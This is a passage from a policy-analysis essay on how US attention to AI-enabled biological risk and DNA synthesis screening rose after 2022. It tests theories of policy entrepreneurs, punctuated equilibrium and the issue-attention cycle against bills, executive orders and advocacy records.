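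Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, probably does too. Besides the gene synthesis bill, he and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act in July 2023, which would have had the health department's preparedness office assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or weapons. In November Markey chaired a Senate hearing at which a biosecurity expert asked Congress to extend the screening rule. He later claimed some credit for the order, saying in *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from Rep. Julia Brownley's office, that the order advanced measures from his bill.

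Budd also sponsored that month's other screening bill, the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, with the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper. Both senators took a position early, but the bills are most of the evidence that they were policy entrepreneurs, and senators ordinarily sponsor bills. It would be easy to call them entrepreneurs in hindsight because screening later succeeded elsewhere.

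Few of the sponsors persisted. In the bills that Mehta and Hopkins list, the lead sponsors were Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick in 2024, Andrea Salinas and McCormick in 2025, and Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in 2026. Only McCormick appears in more than one year. If Kingdon was right about persistence, the people to study are those who kept working on the issue as the sponsors changed.

### Biosecurity organisations and AI companies

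The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is one of them. Its director, Inglesby (2023), in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, testified before Markey's subcommittee on 8 November 2023, nine days after Biden signed the order. He had three requests for Congress:

- It should give the health department authority to require every buyer of synthetic DNA or RNA, whatever their funding, to use suppliers that screen.
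- It should commission a rapid assessment of whether the order would deal with the most severe biological risks.
- It should require developers of risky models to test them, and have an agency audit the models and report on what further powers it would need if a model failed.

The testimony shows how an advocate can define a problem. The hearing was about AI in health care, but near the start Inglesby urged the senators to prioritize two dangers: the return of viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and the creation of new ones that could start a pandemic. He discussed earlier diagnoses and faster drug development only after setting out those dangers and his requests. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains why this can work better than supplying more evidence. More research can reduce uncertainty about a problem's size, but it can't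 settle which of several problems officials think they are facing. An advocate who settles that question also influences what evidence officials ask for next.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had been building a team for longer. In 2020 it founded a steering committee on pandemic preparedness with members of Congress and former officials, and the committee held more than 20 sessions for congressional offices over the next three years. The Center's *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (2024) was a joint submission with three other organisations to a national commission on biotechnology. Pannu (2025), another scholar at the Center, testified on AI and biosecurity before a House subcommittee two years after Inglesby testified. The Center meets nearly every part of the definition of a policy entrepreneur, although the hearing came too late to have affected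 the order.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also passes, because its work since 2020 on free screening software is a clear case of leading by example. Its most visible contribution in 2023 was a report on AI and the life sciences, which appeared after officials had finished the order. NTI released the report on 30 October, the day Biden signed, and presented it at a lunch on Capitol Hill on the day of Inglesby's testimony. The report recommended an international forum on safeguards for AI models, a more agile approach to national governance, and more research.

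Among AI developers, Anthropic has the best claim to being a policy entrepreneur. It tested its own models for biological risk, and Amodei argued for a wider testing regime in his Senate testimony in July 2023. OpenAI was doing similar work. Both had commercial reasons to influence the rules, which Kingdon's definition allows. But they were entrepreneurs for testing AI models. Their best-known intervention on DNA came much later, when the heads of several AI companies signed the 2026 open letter that prompted an inquiry by Sen. Jon Ossoff's office.

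### Who paid for the advocacy

Kingdon lists money among the resources policy entrepreneurs use, and in this case some of it came from philanthropists. Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the Johns Hopkins Center $16 million in 2017 and has also supported NTI's biosecurity work. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND staff had played a key role in drafting Biden's order, especially its reporting requirements for the most powerful AI systems. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

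Inglesby told the senators that his Center conducts independent research and had spent 25 years working to protect people from epidemics, and RAND's stated policy is that funders do not determine its findings. The dates partly support the Center's claim, because Gronvall was writing about screening seven years before the 2017 grant. A grant can still make a difference without changing anyone's opinion, by paying for more staff, briefings and years of work on a subject the funder already cares about.

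Sentinel Bio, which began its work after the order, is open about its goals. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set a goal that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also write that they would give less priority to measures they have long championed if the technology made those measures less useful. A group that kept this promise would differ from one that attaches the same remedy to whatever problem is in the news.

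### A test of influence

Someone who meets the definition of a policy entrepreneur has tried to influence policy, but may not have made any difference. A fair test of influence would look for four things.

1. **A traceable proposal.** There should be a dated document in which the candidate asks for a particular measure. General warnings about AI and biology don't count, because almost any later policy would seem to answer them.
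2. **Timing.** The proposal has to come before the decision, with enough time for officials to use it. This can rule a candidate out but proves little by itself, since many people had made proposals by October 2023.
3. **Matching text.** The decision should contain what the candidate asked for. Unusual details are the best evidence, such as a particular deadline or method of enforcement that nobody else had suggested.
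4. **A comparable effort that failed.** If the same proposal failed when nobody was promoting it, and other conditions were similar, the entrepreneur probably mattered. If it failed even with able people behind it, something else must have made the difference.

Later documents can be easier to trace to their sources than the executive order, which has no footnotes, so a researcher has to compare its wording with earlier proposals. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2024), members of Congress asked the White House for regular stress tests of DNA suppliers. The letter's footnotes cite think-tank reports, including NTI's from the previous October, though writers choose which sources to acknowledge.

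### The funding condition, from proposal to order

The condition on DNA purchases is a good case for the test because it is a specific measure and three candidates could plausibly be credited with it.

| Part of the test | Federal advisory board, 2006 | Eshoo and Markey, July 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable proposal | A condition on federal research money | A bill for mandatory screening standards | Calls for a purchasing rule, as Inglesby described them after the order |
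| Time before the order | Almost 17 years | 101 days | Some time before, by Inglesby's account |
| Match with the order | Very close | Same aim, but a broader mandate | Close, but the Center wanted to cover all buyers |
| Comparable failure | Officials chose voluntary guidance after 2006 | The bill did not pass | Congress did not extend the rule to all buyers |

The closest match is also the oldest, which makes it harder to credit the campaigners of 2023. The advisory board gave officials advice they had asked for, and its recommendation went unused through three presidencies, but the idea was available to everyone who came later. Two documents may resemble each other because one influenced the other or because both drew on the same earlier source, and here a common source is at least as likely.

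The timing of Eshoo and Markey's bill supports the case that it mattered. An advocacy group's summary, ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, says it was the first to propose mandatory screening standards. That can be true only of Congress, since the advisory board had called for mandatory standards in 2006 and Maryland had considered a bill in 2021. The White House may well have read the 2023 bill, and Markey was entitled to point out the resemblance. But officials in the health department had begun revising the screening guidance before either sponsor took up the subject, so they would have known about the option without the bill.

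Inglesby testified that, as he understood it, the White House limited the rule to purchases made with federal money because the executive branch had no authority to regulate others. If he was right, the clearest difference between what his Center wanted and what it got came from the limits of presidential power, not from weak advocacy. It is also less likely that any advocate chose this feature of the rule.

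The order's studies of AI and biological risk are a similar case. Markey and Budd had wanted the health department's preparedness office to assess the danger. The White House instead gave one study to the Department of Homeland Security and had the Department of Defense commission another. Inglesby complained that neither study had to go to Congress or recommend legislation, and suggested that the preparedness office produce a further report. The administration had accepted the need for an assessment but not the arrangement its advocates preferred, which is consistent with officials agreeing with the advocates in general but writing their own plan.

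The long campaign for screening probably influenced the order, because the White House adopted an idea that specialists had kept alive and improved. The evidence doesn't show that any particular person or organisation in 2023 was necessary. The evidence for RAND's role in the reporting requirements is stronger, because *Politico* relied partly on a recording of an internal meeting not meant for outsiders. Even so, people sometimes overstate their influence to colleagues, and the recording doesn't show what the White House would have done without RAND.

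### The problem of hindsight

A common objection to the theory is that researchers start with a successful policy and then look for the person behind it. They will nearly always find one, because most proposals have a determined supporter. Equally persistent supporters of failed policies look stubborn, or their behaviour goes unrecorded. Mintrom's examples of entrepreneurial qualities include Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing, Gandhi's campaign for Indian independence and Obama's health care law. These are all successes, so they can't show whether people with the same qualities usually succeed.

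Entrepreneurs may also choose when to act. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, draws on Baumgartner and Jones's observation that political actors put their effort where success is likely. Cairney notes that entrepreneurs can sometimes create an opportunity in a small political system, but that Kingdon compared those in US federal politics to surfers waiting for a big wave. By July 2023 it was obvious that policymakers in Washington wanted to do something about AI, so the many proposals made that month could be a result of the policy window as much as a cause of it.

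The best reply comes from studies that include failures. Kingdon's 23 case studies covered some subjects that never became prominent, and he judged entrepreneurs to be very or somewhat important in 15 cases and unimportant in only three. Mintrom's 1997 study of school choice is stronger because it included states where the idea made no progress, and the link between entrepreneurs and success held after he allowed for other differences between the states, such as opposition from teachers' unions. This largely answers the complaint about studying only successes. It answers Shockley's point less well, since entrepreneurs could have been more active in states where success was already more likely for reasons the study didn't measure. The people Mintrom surveyed may also have remembered successful advocates better than unsuccessful ones.

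Researchers can also limit hindsight bias by setting the criteria for a policy entrepreneur before naming anyone. *Identifying policy entrepreneurs of public sector accounting agenda setting in Australia* does this for a reform of accounting standards, using interviews and archives to find people who met the criteria. It concludes that the entrepreneurs' actions caused two official bodies to lose control of their own agendas. That claim is more specific than saying somebody was influential, and other researchers could check it. But the reform reached the agenda, so the study can't show how often similar people fail.

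A policy entrepreneur's failure to get a subject onto the agenda does not prove that they did poor work. Brookings lists reasons why subjects never reach the agenda, including officials' limited time, competing demands, political disagreements and outside shocks, and any of these could stop an able entrepreneur.

Enough screening proposals have failed to allow a rough comparison with the rule that Biden adopted in October 2023. The 2006 recommendation had the backing of an official board, Gronvall testified for the Maryland bill, and the bills of July 2023 had sponsors from both parties, so none of them lacked a credible advocate. In November 2023 Inglesby asked Congress for a wider version of Biden's rule. He had the same expertise and allies as before, and interest in AI was as high as it had been in October, but Biden had been able to act alone and the wider version needed Congress. Three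 years later Congress had still not passed it, and the Congressional Research Service was describing laboratory oversight as a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance.

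## Punctuated equilibrium: long stability, then a burst of attention

The funding condition on DNA purchases came suddenly after a wait of almost seventeen years, which is consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's theory. They thought that the same arrangements that keep a policy stable for years also make it change abruptly when it finally does.

### How stability turns into a burst

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call the specialists' handling of many subjects at once parallel processing, and contrast it with the serial processing of a president or Congress. A subject usually has to move from the first to the second before policy changes much, and that move happens roughly like this:

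1. A small group of agencies, committees and interested firms takes charge of a subject and becomes its policy subsystem. If a single interest dominates the group, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly.
2. A simple, widely accepted image protects the group. When the public thinks of a subject as technical and well run, outsiders have little reason to get involved.
3. The group deals with complaints by making small adjustments. This is negative feedback, which works like a thermostat, because any push away from the usual policy sets off a response that brings it back.
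4. Conditions go on changing while the policy stays much the same, so the policy fits them less and less well.
5. Somebody presents the subject in a new way, and people who had ignored it decide that it concerns them. Some of them have authority in another venue. Their involvement attracts press coverage, which attracts more people. This is positive feedback, in which one change makes further changes more likely.

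A disaster too big to ignore can trigger a burst of attention, but after years of pressure a minor event may be enough. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to adding grains of sand to a pile one at a time, which causes many small landslides and a few huge ones.

Their best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1940s Congress gave one joint committee exclusive jurisdiction over it, and people came to associate it with economic progress and technical expertise. Opponents later drew attention to danger and environmental damage. As that image spread, other congressional committees, the courts and state governments got involved, and the specialists lost control. Congress abolished the joint committee in August 1977, almost twenty months before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the turning point.

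### Under-reaction, then over-reaction

The original theory was about subsystems. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) extended it into a general account of how governments choose, based on what they call disproportionate information processing.

Officials constantly receive information about possible problems and ignore most of it most of the time. When a problem does get their attention, they respond in one large step, rather than giving it slightly more attention and a slightly stronger policy each time it gets slightly worse. The response is out of proportion to that year's news, but it may still be about right, or even too small, given everything they had ignored before.

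Policy can change even if nobody's preferences do. An official may always have cared about both cheap, fast research and protection against attack. If she thinks mostly about research in one year and attack in another, she may reach opposite decisions about the same screening proposal.

The statistical evidence comes largely from budgets, because governments record them every year in a common unit. Researchers calculate the percentage change in each spending category from one year to the next and plot how often changes of each size occur. The plot has a tall, narrow centre, few moderate changes and heavy tails, meaning many more extreme changes than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would have. If governments responded proportionately, the plot should look roughly normal, because many unrelated influences added together tend to produce a bell curve.

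Kurtosis puts a number on this shape. For *n* yearly changes *x* with mean *μ*, it is

kurtosis = [Σ(*x* − *μ*)⁴ / *n*] ÷ [Σ(*x* − *μ*)² / *n*]²

The fourth power gives great weight to values far from the mean, so heavy tails raise the result. A normal distribution scores 3.

One or two extreme values can dominate that figure, so many researchers prefer L-kurtosis. It is based on random draws of four yearly changes. For each draw, the calculation takes the distance between the largest and smallest changes and subtracts three times the distance between the middle two. L-kurtosis is the average of this result over all possible draws, divided by twice the average distance between two changes drawn at random. A normal distribution scores about 0.12, and no distribution can score more than 1.

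Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, calculated an L-kurtosis of 0.571 for 3,581 yearly changes in US federal spending between 1947 and 2009, more than four times the value for a normal distribution. It was lower (0.454) for mandatory programmes such as pensions, where a formula mostly determines spending, and higher (0.622) for defence. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same general pattern in several countries, though its strength varied with their institutions.

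Heavy tails are evidence of disproportionate attention only if the problems themselves change smoothly, and Baumgartner and Epp show that some don't. Hurricane damage varies widely from year to year, while the number of older Americans rises steadily. In their data, spending on disaster relief had more than two dozen extreme changes and Social Security, the public pension system, had none. Disaster spending therefore jumps partly because disaster damage does, and to that extent the response is proportionate. Similarly, if AI systems became much more capable in 2022 and 2023, a leap in official attention was not necessarily disproportionate.

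Whether a change counts as a punctuation also depends on the threshold researchers use. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) opens with Social Security as an example. Congress transformed the programme in 1950, after a decade of minor adjustments, and spending rose by 25 per cent in one year and 37 per cent in the next. Baumgartner and Epp count only the most extreme 5 per cent of changes at each end of the distribution, and the Social Security change apparently doesn't meet that standard.

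Baumgartner and Epp found that extreme budget changes were about as common in a new president's first budget (10.1 per cent of all changes) as in later ones (10.0 per cent). This counts somewhat against Kingdon's view that a new administration is a common opening for change, but it doesn't refute him, because budgets are a poor guide to what officials discuss. It is still a reason not to expect bursts to follow elections, and the burst of concern about AI-bio risk came in Biden's third year.

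All of these studies pool many spending categories over several decades. Jones and colleagues explain that they have little choice, because long enough records of single policies aren't available. Pooling can show that American government tends to change in jumps, but not that the attention to AI-bio risk in 2023 was one of them. That claim has to depend on evidence about the subject's image and venues.

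### From health agencies to AI and national security venues

Before 2022, screening belonged to something like a subsystem centred on the US health department. In 2006 the federal advisory board listed the existing rules that touched on synthetic pathogens. According to Epstein and colleagues, these included the health and agriculture departments' controls on dangerous agents, research guidelines first issued by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976, and a laboratory safety manual from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The NIH guidelines called on research institutions to set up their own biosafety committees. The health department wrote the 2010 guidance for DNA suppliers, and the suppliers' associations wrote the protocols. People in this group mostly saw screening as a sensible precaution in a valuable field of research.

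The suppliers themselves had lobbied for clear rules, so this was hardly a monopoly like the nuclear one. Inattention often kept policy from changing. Jones and colleagues distinguish the costs of getting people to agree from cognitive costs, which arise because people don't realise there is a decision to make. Officials bargained somewhat before settling on voluntary guidance, but the lapse of the 2018 review looks more like a cognitive cost.

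The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA, but Mehta and Hopkins note that the market then shifted towards shorter strands. This shift had nothing to do with AI, and it is a reasonable example of pressure for change building while policy stays the same.

Mehta and Hopkins's list of policy actions on screening shows the change of venue. Two of the three federal documents before 2022 came from the health department or its advisory board. Of the 18 since then, 7 came from members of Congress, 5 from the White House, 2 from the standards institute NIST, 2 from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and 1 each from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. None came from the health department. The list omits the department's October 2023 guidance, but including it would bring the department's share to only 1 in 19.

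Executive Order 14110 reinforced the move by giving screening tasks to agencies with their own reasons to care, such as the Department of Homeland Security, which was concerned with terrorism in general.

Security agencies, however, had been part of the subsystem from early on, and they became more prominent in it after 2022. The smallpox law of 2004 was a section of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. Two years later, the FBI helped the suppliers' first consortium design a procedure for reporting suspicious orders. The new venue was AI policy, where officials had previously paid very little attention to pathogens.

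The policy image has changed less than one would expect from the theory. In the debate over AI, politicians began to talk about biological attack as a danger of frontier technology. But everyday policy work seems to have stayed mostly focused on biology, judging by the titles in Mehta and Hopkins's list. Only 4 of the 18 recent federal entries mention AI in the title: Eshoo's letter, Biden's order, a NIST announcement and a Homeland Security roadmap, all dated between October 2022 and March 2024. The other titles are about gene synthesis, nucleic acids, biotechnology or biodefence, and President Trump's order of May 2025 returned the subject to the safety of biological research.

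Titles are a crude measure. For example, the White House science office presented its 2024 framework as a response to AI, but the title mentions only nucleic acid synthesis. Still, the two images seem to have existed side by side, whereas in the nuclear case a hostile image replaced a friendly one. The frontier-technology image helped the subject reach a president who was preparing an AI order, while specialists and most bill sponsors kept describing the subject much as before.

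In a 1991 passage reproduced in the blog post *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner and Jones define the most drastic outcome, "subsystem collapse", as a change that lets in interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry". Nothing like that happened here. The larger DNA suppliers supported binding rules, the AI companies that joined the discussion did not oppose them, and the government based its new funding rule on the health department's existing guidance. New people joined, but the old specialists kept much of their influence.

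### Counting the burst

Mehta and Hopkins compare 3 federal actions in the 12 years from 2006 to 2018 with 18 in the 4 years since 2022, an eighteenfold rise from 0.25 a year to 4.5. Their periods leave out 2019 to 2021, when the list has no federal entries, and the second period runs into early 2026. Counting from January 2006 to December 2021 and from January 2022 to March 2026 gives about 0.19 and 4.2 a year, which is closer to a 23-fold rise. The increase is large by either count, but it starts from a rate close to zero.

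The table breaks down the recent entries by year and by type.

| Year | Federal actions | Change from previous year | Executive orders and funding rules | Bills | Letters | Reports, strategies and notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | +3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | +3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2025 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026, to March | 1 | Part-year only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

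All three federal entries for 2022 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, the earliest by eleven weeks. The rise from zero to three that year is as large as any later yearly increase. If the list fairly measures attention, ChatGPT can't have been the only trigger, because the burst had already begun.

That conclusion depends on two fairly general documents, an executive order of September 2022 that was mainly about promoting the American biotechnology industry and the national biodefence strategy of that October. Of the three entries for 2022, only Eshoo's letter was about AI, and without the other two the rise would seem to begin in 2023. But the strategy reasonably belongs on the list, which also includes the 2018 version. The most natural reading is that the pandemic and the growth of biotechnology started the increase in activity on screening, and that alarm about AI then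 helped to sustain it. Fifteen of the 18 actions came after ChatGPT's release, so it could have influenced most of them.

The peak came in 2024, the year after Biden's order. This could be positive feedback, in which one decision draws in new participants who then make their own proposals. But some of the activity was follow-up work. The order required the funding framework that the White House science office published in April, and NIST's announcement in February was probably part of the standards work the order had assigned it. To measure how interest spread, a researcher would count only the actions that nobody had been instructed to take.

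The 2024 peak is mostly in the kinds of activity that are easier to produce. Presidential orders and funding rules stayed at one a year from 2022 to 2025. Everything else rose from 2 in 2022 to 3 in 2023 and 6 in 2024, then fell back to 2 in 2025.

The list is probably somewhat biased towards recent years too. It includes one representative's letter from 2022 but omits the far more substantial draft guidance that the government published in November 2009. Old letters, notices and failed bills are easy to overlook, and anyone compiling such a list in 2026 will know the recent ones better. Counting documents from the earlier period just as generously would raise its total and make the increase less steep.

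### Why the list can't supply a kurtosis figure

There are only 19 yearly changes in the count between 2006 and 2025. Ten are zero, six are increases or decreases of one, and three are larger (two increases of three and a decrease of four). This looks like the tall centre and heavy tails that Baumgartner and Jones describe, and the kurtosis is about 5.2, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

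The figure is very weak evidence. Leaving out just one change, the drop in 2025, lowers it to about 4.1. Any count of rare events will also be zero in most years, so the distribution of its yearly changes will have a tall centre whether or not anyone is processing information disproportionately. The budget studies avoid this problem because every spending category has some money in it nearly every year. That also lets them use percentage changes, which are undefined when the starting value is zero.

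The order of the changes is another problem, because all three large ones fall within the last four years of the series. Jones and colleagues caution that consecutive extreme values may indicate general instability, whereas a punctuation should have stable periods before and after it. It will take several more years of data to tell whether this is a punctuation or general instability.

### Wider counts of attention

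A better test would use a broader and longer series, but each published series covers only part of the subject. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*, an annual survey of the field, found that mentions of AI in the *Congressional Record* more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–18 and that of 2019–20. The *Record* prints the text of some bills, so one long bill can add many mentions, but an increase this large is unlikely to be an accident. Congressional attention to AI was therefore growing rapidly at least two years before ChatGPT, with little sign that it extended to biology.

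The count of AI-related bills mentioned earlier, which spans ChatGPT's launch, more than doubled from 2022 to 2023. Some of the increase would probably have happened without ChatGPT, because a new Congress began in January 2023. Bills expire at the end of each Congress and members often reintroduce them in the next, so the first year of a Congress tends to produce more bills than the second.

DeLeo and colleagues' count of disease mentions stops in 2020. There doesn't seem to be a published count of passages in Congress that mention AI and biological weapons together. Producing one would not be hard, and a quarterly count from about 2015 to 2026 would show whether the two subjects began to appear together before November 2022, and whether the increase was sudden or gradual.

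Baumgartner and colleagues' account of crime policy is persuasive because it combines several data series. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose at about the same time. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Even with this evidence, Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of the three increases started the process, because each encouraged the others. For AI-bio risk, only official activity has a nearly continuous record, so the case for a self-reinforcing burst is weaker than it was for crime.

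Mehta and Hopkins's list also leaves out attention to AI and biology unrelated to DNA orders. By November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senators had introduced bills on preparing biological data for AI models and on standards and evaluation tools for AI. Another bill would have required the next federal biodefence assessment to examine the risks of engineering biology. A list of actions on the whole subject would be longer and might well peak after 2024.

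### A burst of attention is not a change in law

Jones and colleagues rank the stages of American policymaking by how hard they are to complete. It is easier to get a subject discussed than to get serious attention for a particular proposal, easier to get a hearing on a bill than a vote, and easier to pass a bill in one chamber than to make it law. They predicted that the harder stages would have longer quiet periods and more extreme jumps. Their comparison of 15 datasets, including newspaper coverage, budgets and the stock market, supports this.

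Social Security shows how long the delay between a burst of attention and major change can be. Members of Congress introduced 54 bills on it in 1941, and an observer might reasonably have expected a law soon. They introduced 17 in 1943, committees held hearings, and two presidents asked for reform. But Congress passed only two very minor adjustments between the 1939 law and the program's transformation in 1950.

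The congressional record on screening looks similar so far. It consists of five bills and two letters, and none of the bills had become law by November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main enforceable federal penalties were still those of the programme for listed pathogens and toxins, which long predates the concern about chatbots.

Jones and colleagues count executive orders, like statutes, as lawmaking, and by that definition policy did change between 2022 and 2025. But a president can issue an order without persuading Congress, so orders face less of the friction that is supposed to make lawmaking uneven. A sharp rise in executive orders is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting shift than a statute would be.

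The only statute in Mehta and Hopkins's list is California's law on gene purchases by its state universities. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that campaigners who are blocked in one venue can sometimes succeed in another, and that states may act on problems that have not advanced nationally. The California law fits that description, and it passed in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release.

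## How long the theories say attention lasts

California's law on gene purchases stays in force until legislators repeal it, even if they lose interest in synthetic DNA, but attention can fade without anyone voting to end it. Several theories available in late 2023 describe what ends attention and what it leaves behind, though none gives a figure in months or years for how long governments would go on worrying about AI-bio risk.

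The theories also describe different things. Kingdon wrote about officials' opportunities to make a decision, the economist Anthony Downs about the public's interest in a subject, and Baumgartner and Jones about the policies that result. A subject can disappear from the newspapers while an agency works on it full time, so two of these theories can both be right even if they seem to contradict each other.

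### Why policy windows close

Kingdon thought windows stay open only briefly. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes him as saying that people who fail to use one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". A summary of his book at Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists the reasons a window closes: the problem seems to be fixed, people conclude that their efforts are getting nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges for officials to adopt.

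Several of Kingdon's reasons for a policy window closing applied in late 2023. Biden's order gave everyone a decision to point to, and Kingdon says a window can close once people feel they have dealt with a problem, whether or not they have. When Inglesby asked Congress for a wider screening rule nine days after the signing, a senator could already reply that the government had acted. A change of personnel was also likely, because the United States would elect a president in November 2024 and Britain had to hold a general election by January 2025. Both of the leaders most closely associated with the issue could lose office. Specialists had not agreed on a proposal for regulating biological design tools, so any window for doing so could easily close unused.

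Kingdon's account therefore gives some dates to watch, but no duration. "Briefly" can also mean very different lengths of time. The British Labour government kept making major decisions on climate and energy from 2006 to 2010. An analyst could describe those years as one long window or several short ones, and the theory doesn't settle which is right. Anyone using the theory to forecast has to decide beforehand what would count as the window closing.

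### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's sense of crisis mostly follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, and only loosely follows real conditions. He was writing soon after a surge of American concern about the environment, which had changed much less than opinion had. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
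2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a real solution would be expensive and would demand sacrifices, often because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering the second stage.
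5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but programmes created earlier mostly carry on.

Downs wrote that an issue stays prominent "for a short time", but he allowed the stages to vary in length and gave no typical duration. He was also unclear about how widely the cycle applies. He attributed it to most key domestic problems but later wrote that not all major ones go through it. He thought the ones that do generally meet three conditions to some degree.

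One condition is that most people don't suffer from the problem themselves. Downs had in mind problems such as poverty, where the sufferers were numerous but usually under 15 per cent of the population. In 2023 nobody was suffering from an AI-assisted biological attack. Downs expected interest to fade because daily life doesn't remind most people of the problem, and that reasoning applies fully to AI-bio risk. There were also no victims to keep campaigning after everyone else had lost interest. Memories of COVID-19 may have partly reminded people of the risk, since nearly everyone had lived through the pandemic, but those memories were fading.

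Downs's next condition is that the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Chatbots are useful to millions of people and profitable for some very large companies, and cheap synthetic DNA is useful to researchers. How much this matters depends on the remedy. Restricting capable AI models would take something away from all those users, while checking DNA orders would barely affect anyone outside the life sciences. Downs accepted that a technical fix can sometimes remove part of a problem without much sacrifice, and screening is fairly close to that. If he was right that interest fades when people realize how much sacrifice a remedy requires, political interest in controlling AI models should fade sooner than interest in screening. Downs didn't make this prediction, but it follows from his reasoning and is more specific than most of what the theories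 offer.

The remaining condition is that the problem is not exciting, or is no longer exciting. It is hard to tell whether AI-bio risk meets it. An engineered plague is exciting enough to be the plot of a film. But Downs's example was urban riots, which Americans saw on television every night, and he noted that interest dropped when the riots or the coverage stopped. In 2023 there were hearings, tests and warnings about AI-bio risk, but no pictures like those of the riots. New AI models would keep making news, but mostly about AI rather than biology.

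On the whole, the conditions suggest that the issue is prone to fade, but I would give more weight to two mismatches with Downs's theory.

The cycle requires the public to have discovered the problem. Surveys and newspaper studies from 2022 and 2023 show people discovering AI, but give little sign that they had noticed its biological risks. Where only officials and specialists were alarmed, there was little public interest to lose, so the more relevant cycle may be the one for AI as a whole. Downs also believed that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. AI systems were improving quickly in 2023, so any danger from them was more likely to be growing. Because the cycle depends on the public getting bored, it is a weaker guide to a problem that keeps changing.

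### Testing the cycle on government reorganisations

Downs based the cycle on his own observation and did not measure anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it using 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and mid-1982. Peters and Hogwood classed each change as a new organisation, a replacement of an old one (a "succession") or an abolition, then grouped the changes by policy area and decade.

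Government activity in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. To compare these peaks with public concern, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The answers covered twelve policy areas. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them and a decade later in four, including the environment, Downs's own example. In social welfare, government activity peaked first.

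This is reasonable evidence that governments go on working after the public's interest has started to fall, but Peters and Hogwood compared peaks only by decade, so a peak in concern in 1961 and one in reorganisation in 1969 would count as simultaneous. One of the seven matches also rests partly on inference. During the Second World War, Gallup often asked people to name the most important problem other than winning the war, so Peters and Hogwood relied on what they called common sense to place the peak for defence in the 1940s.

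They also tested Downs's claim that an issue gets more attention after its cycle than before it. In five areas, they found on average 66 per cent more activity after the peak decade than before it. But the period they called the 1930s covered less than seven years and the one they called the 1970s more than twelve, which favours the later period. They also included education, although its total activity peaked in the 1970s by their own figures, and they left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s.

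Dividing their counts by the number of years covered gives a more mixed result. Of the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, defence, international affairs and welfare had more activity per year after the peak. Housing and transport had less, with transport falling from about 2.2 changes a year to 1.8. Downs's claim that effort stays permanently higher may be right for some subjects, but this study doesn't establish it as a general rule.

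The finding about successions is more useful for AI-bio risk. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood give several reasons. Sometimes the original need has gone, or a new government has different priorities. Governments that do a lot in a hurry make mistakes they have to correct, and even a successful policy may need a new organisation to develop it further. Someone using their categories in 2023 would have expected officials to rewrite the new screening rules within a few years, and would not have treated a rewrite as proof that the government had lost interest.

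Their measure would have picked up little of what happened in 2023, though, because it counts reorganisations, and Biden's order gave most of its biological tasks to existing agencies.

### Limited room on the agenda

A problem can also lose attention for reasons unrelated to it. Like Simon, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) started from the scarcity of attention. They described the places where people discuss problems, such as newspapers and legislatures, as arenas, each with a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many days for hearings, so a new problem can displace an older one that is still just as serious.

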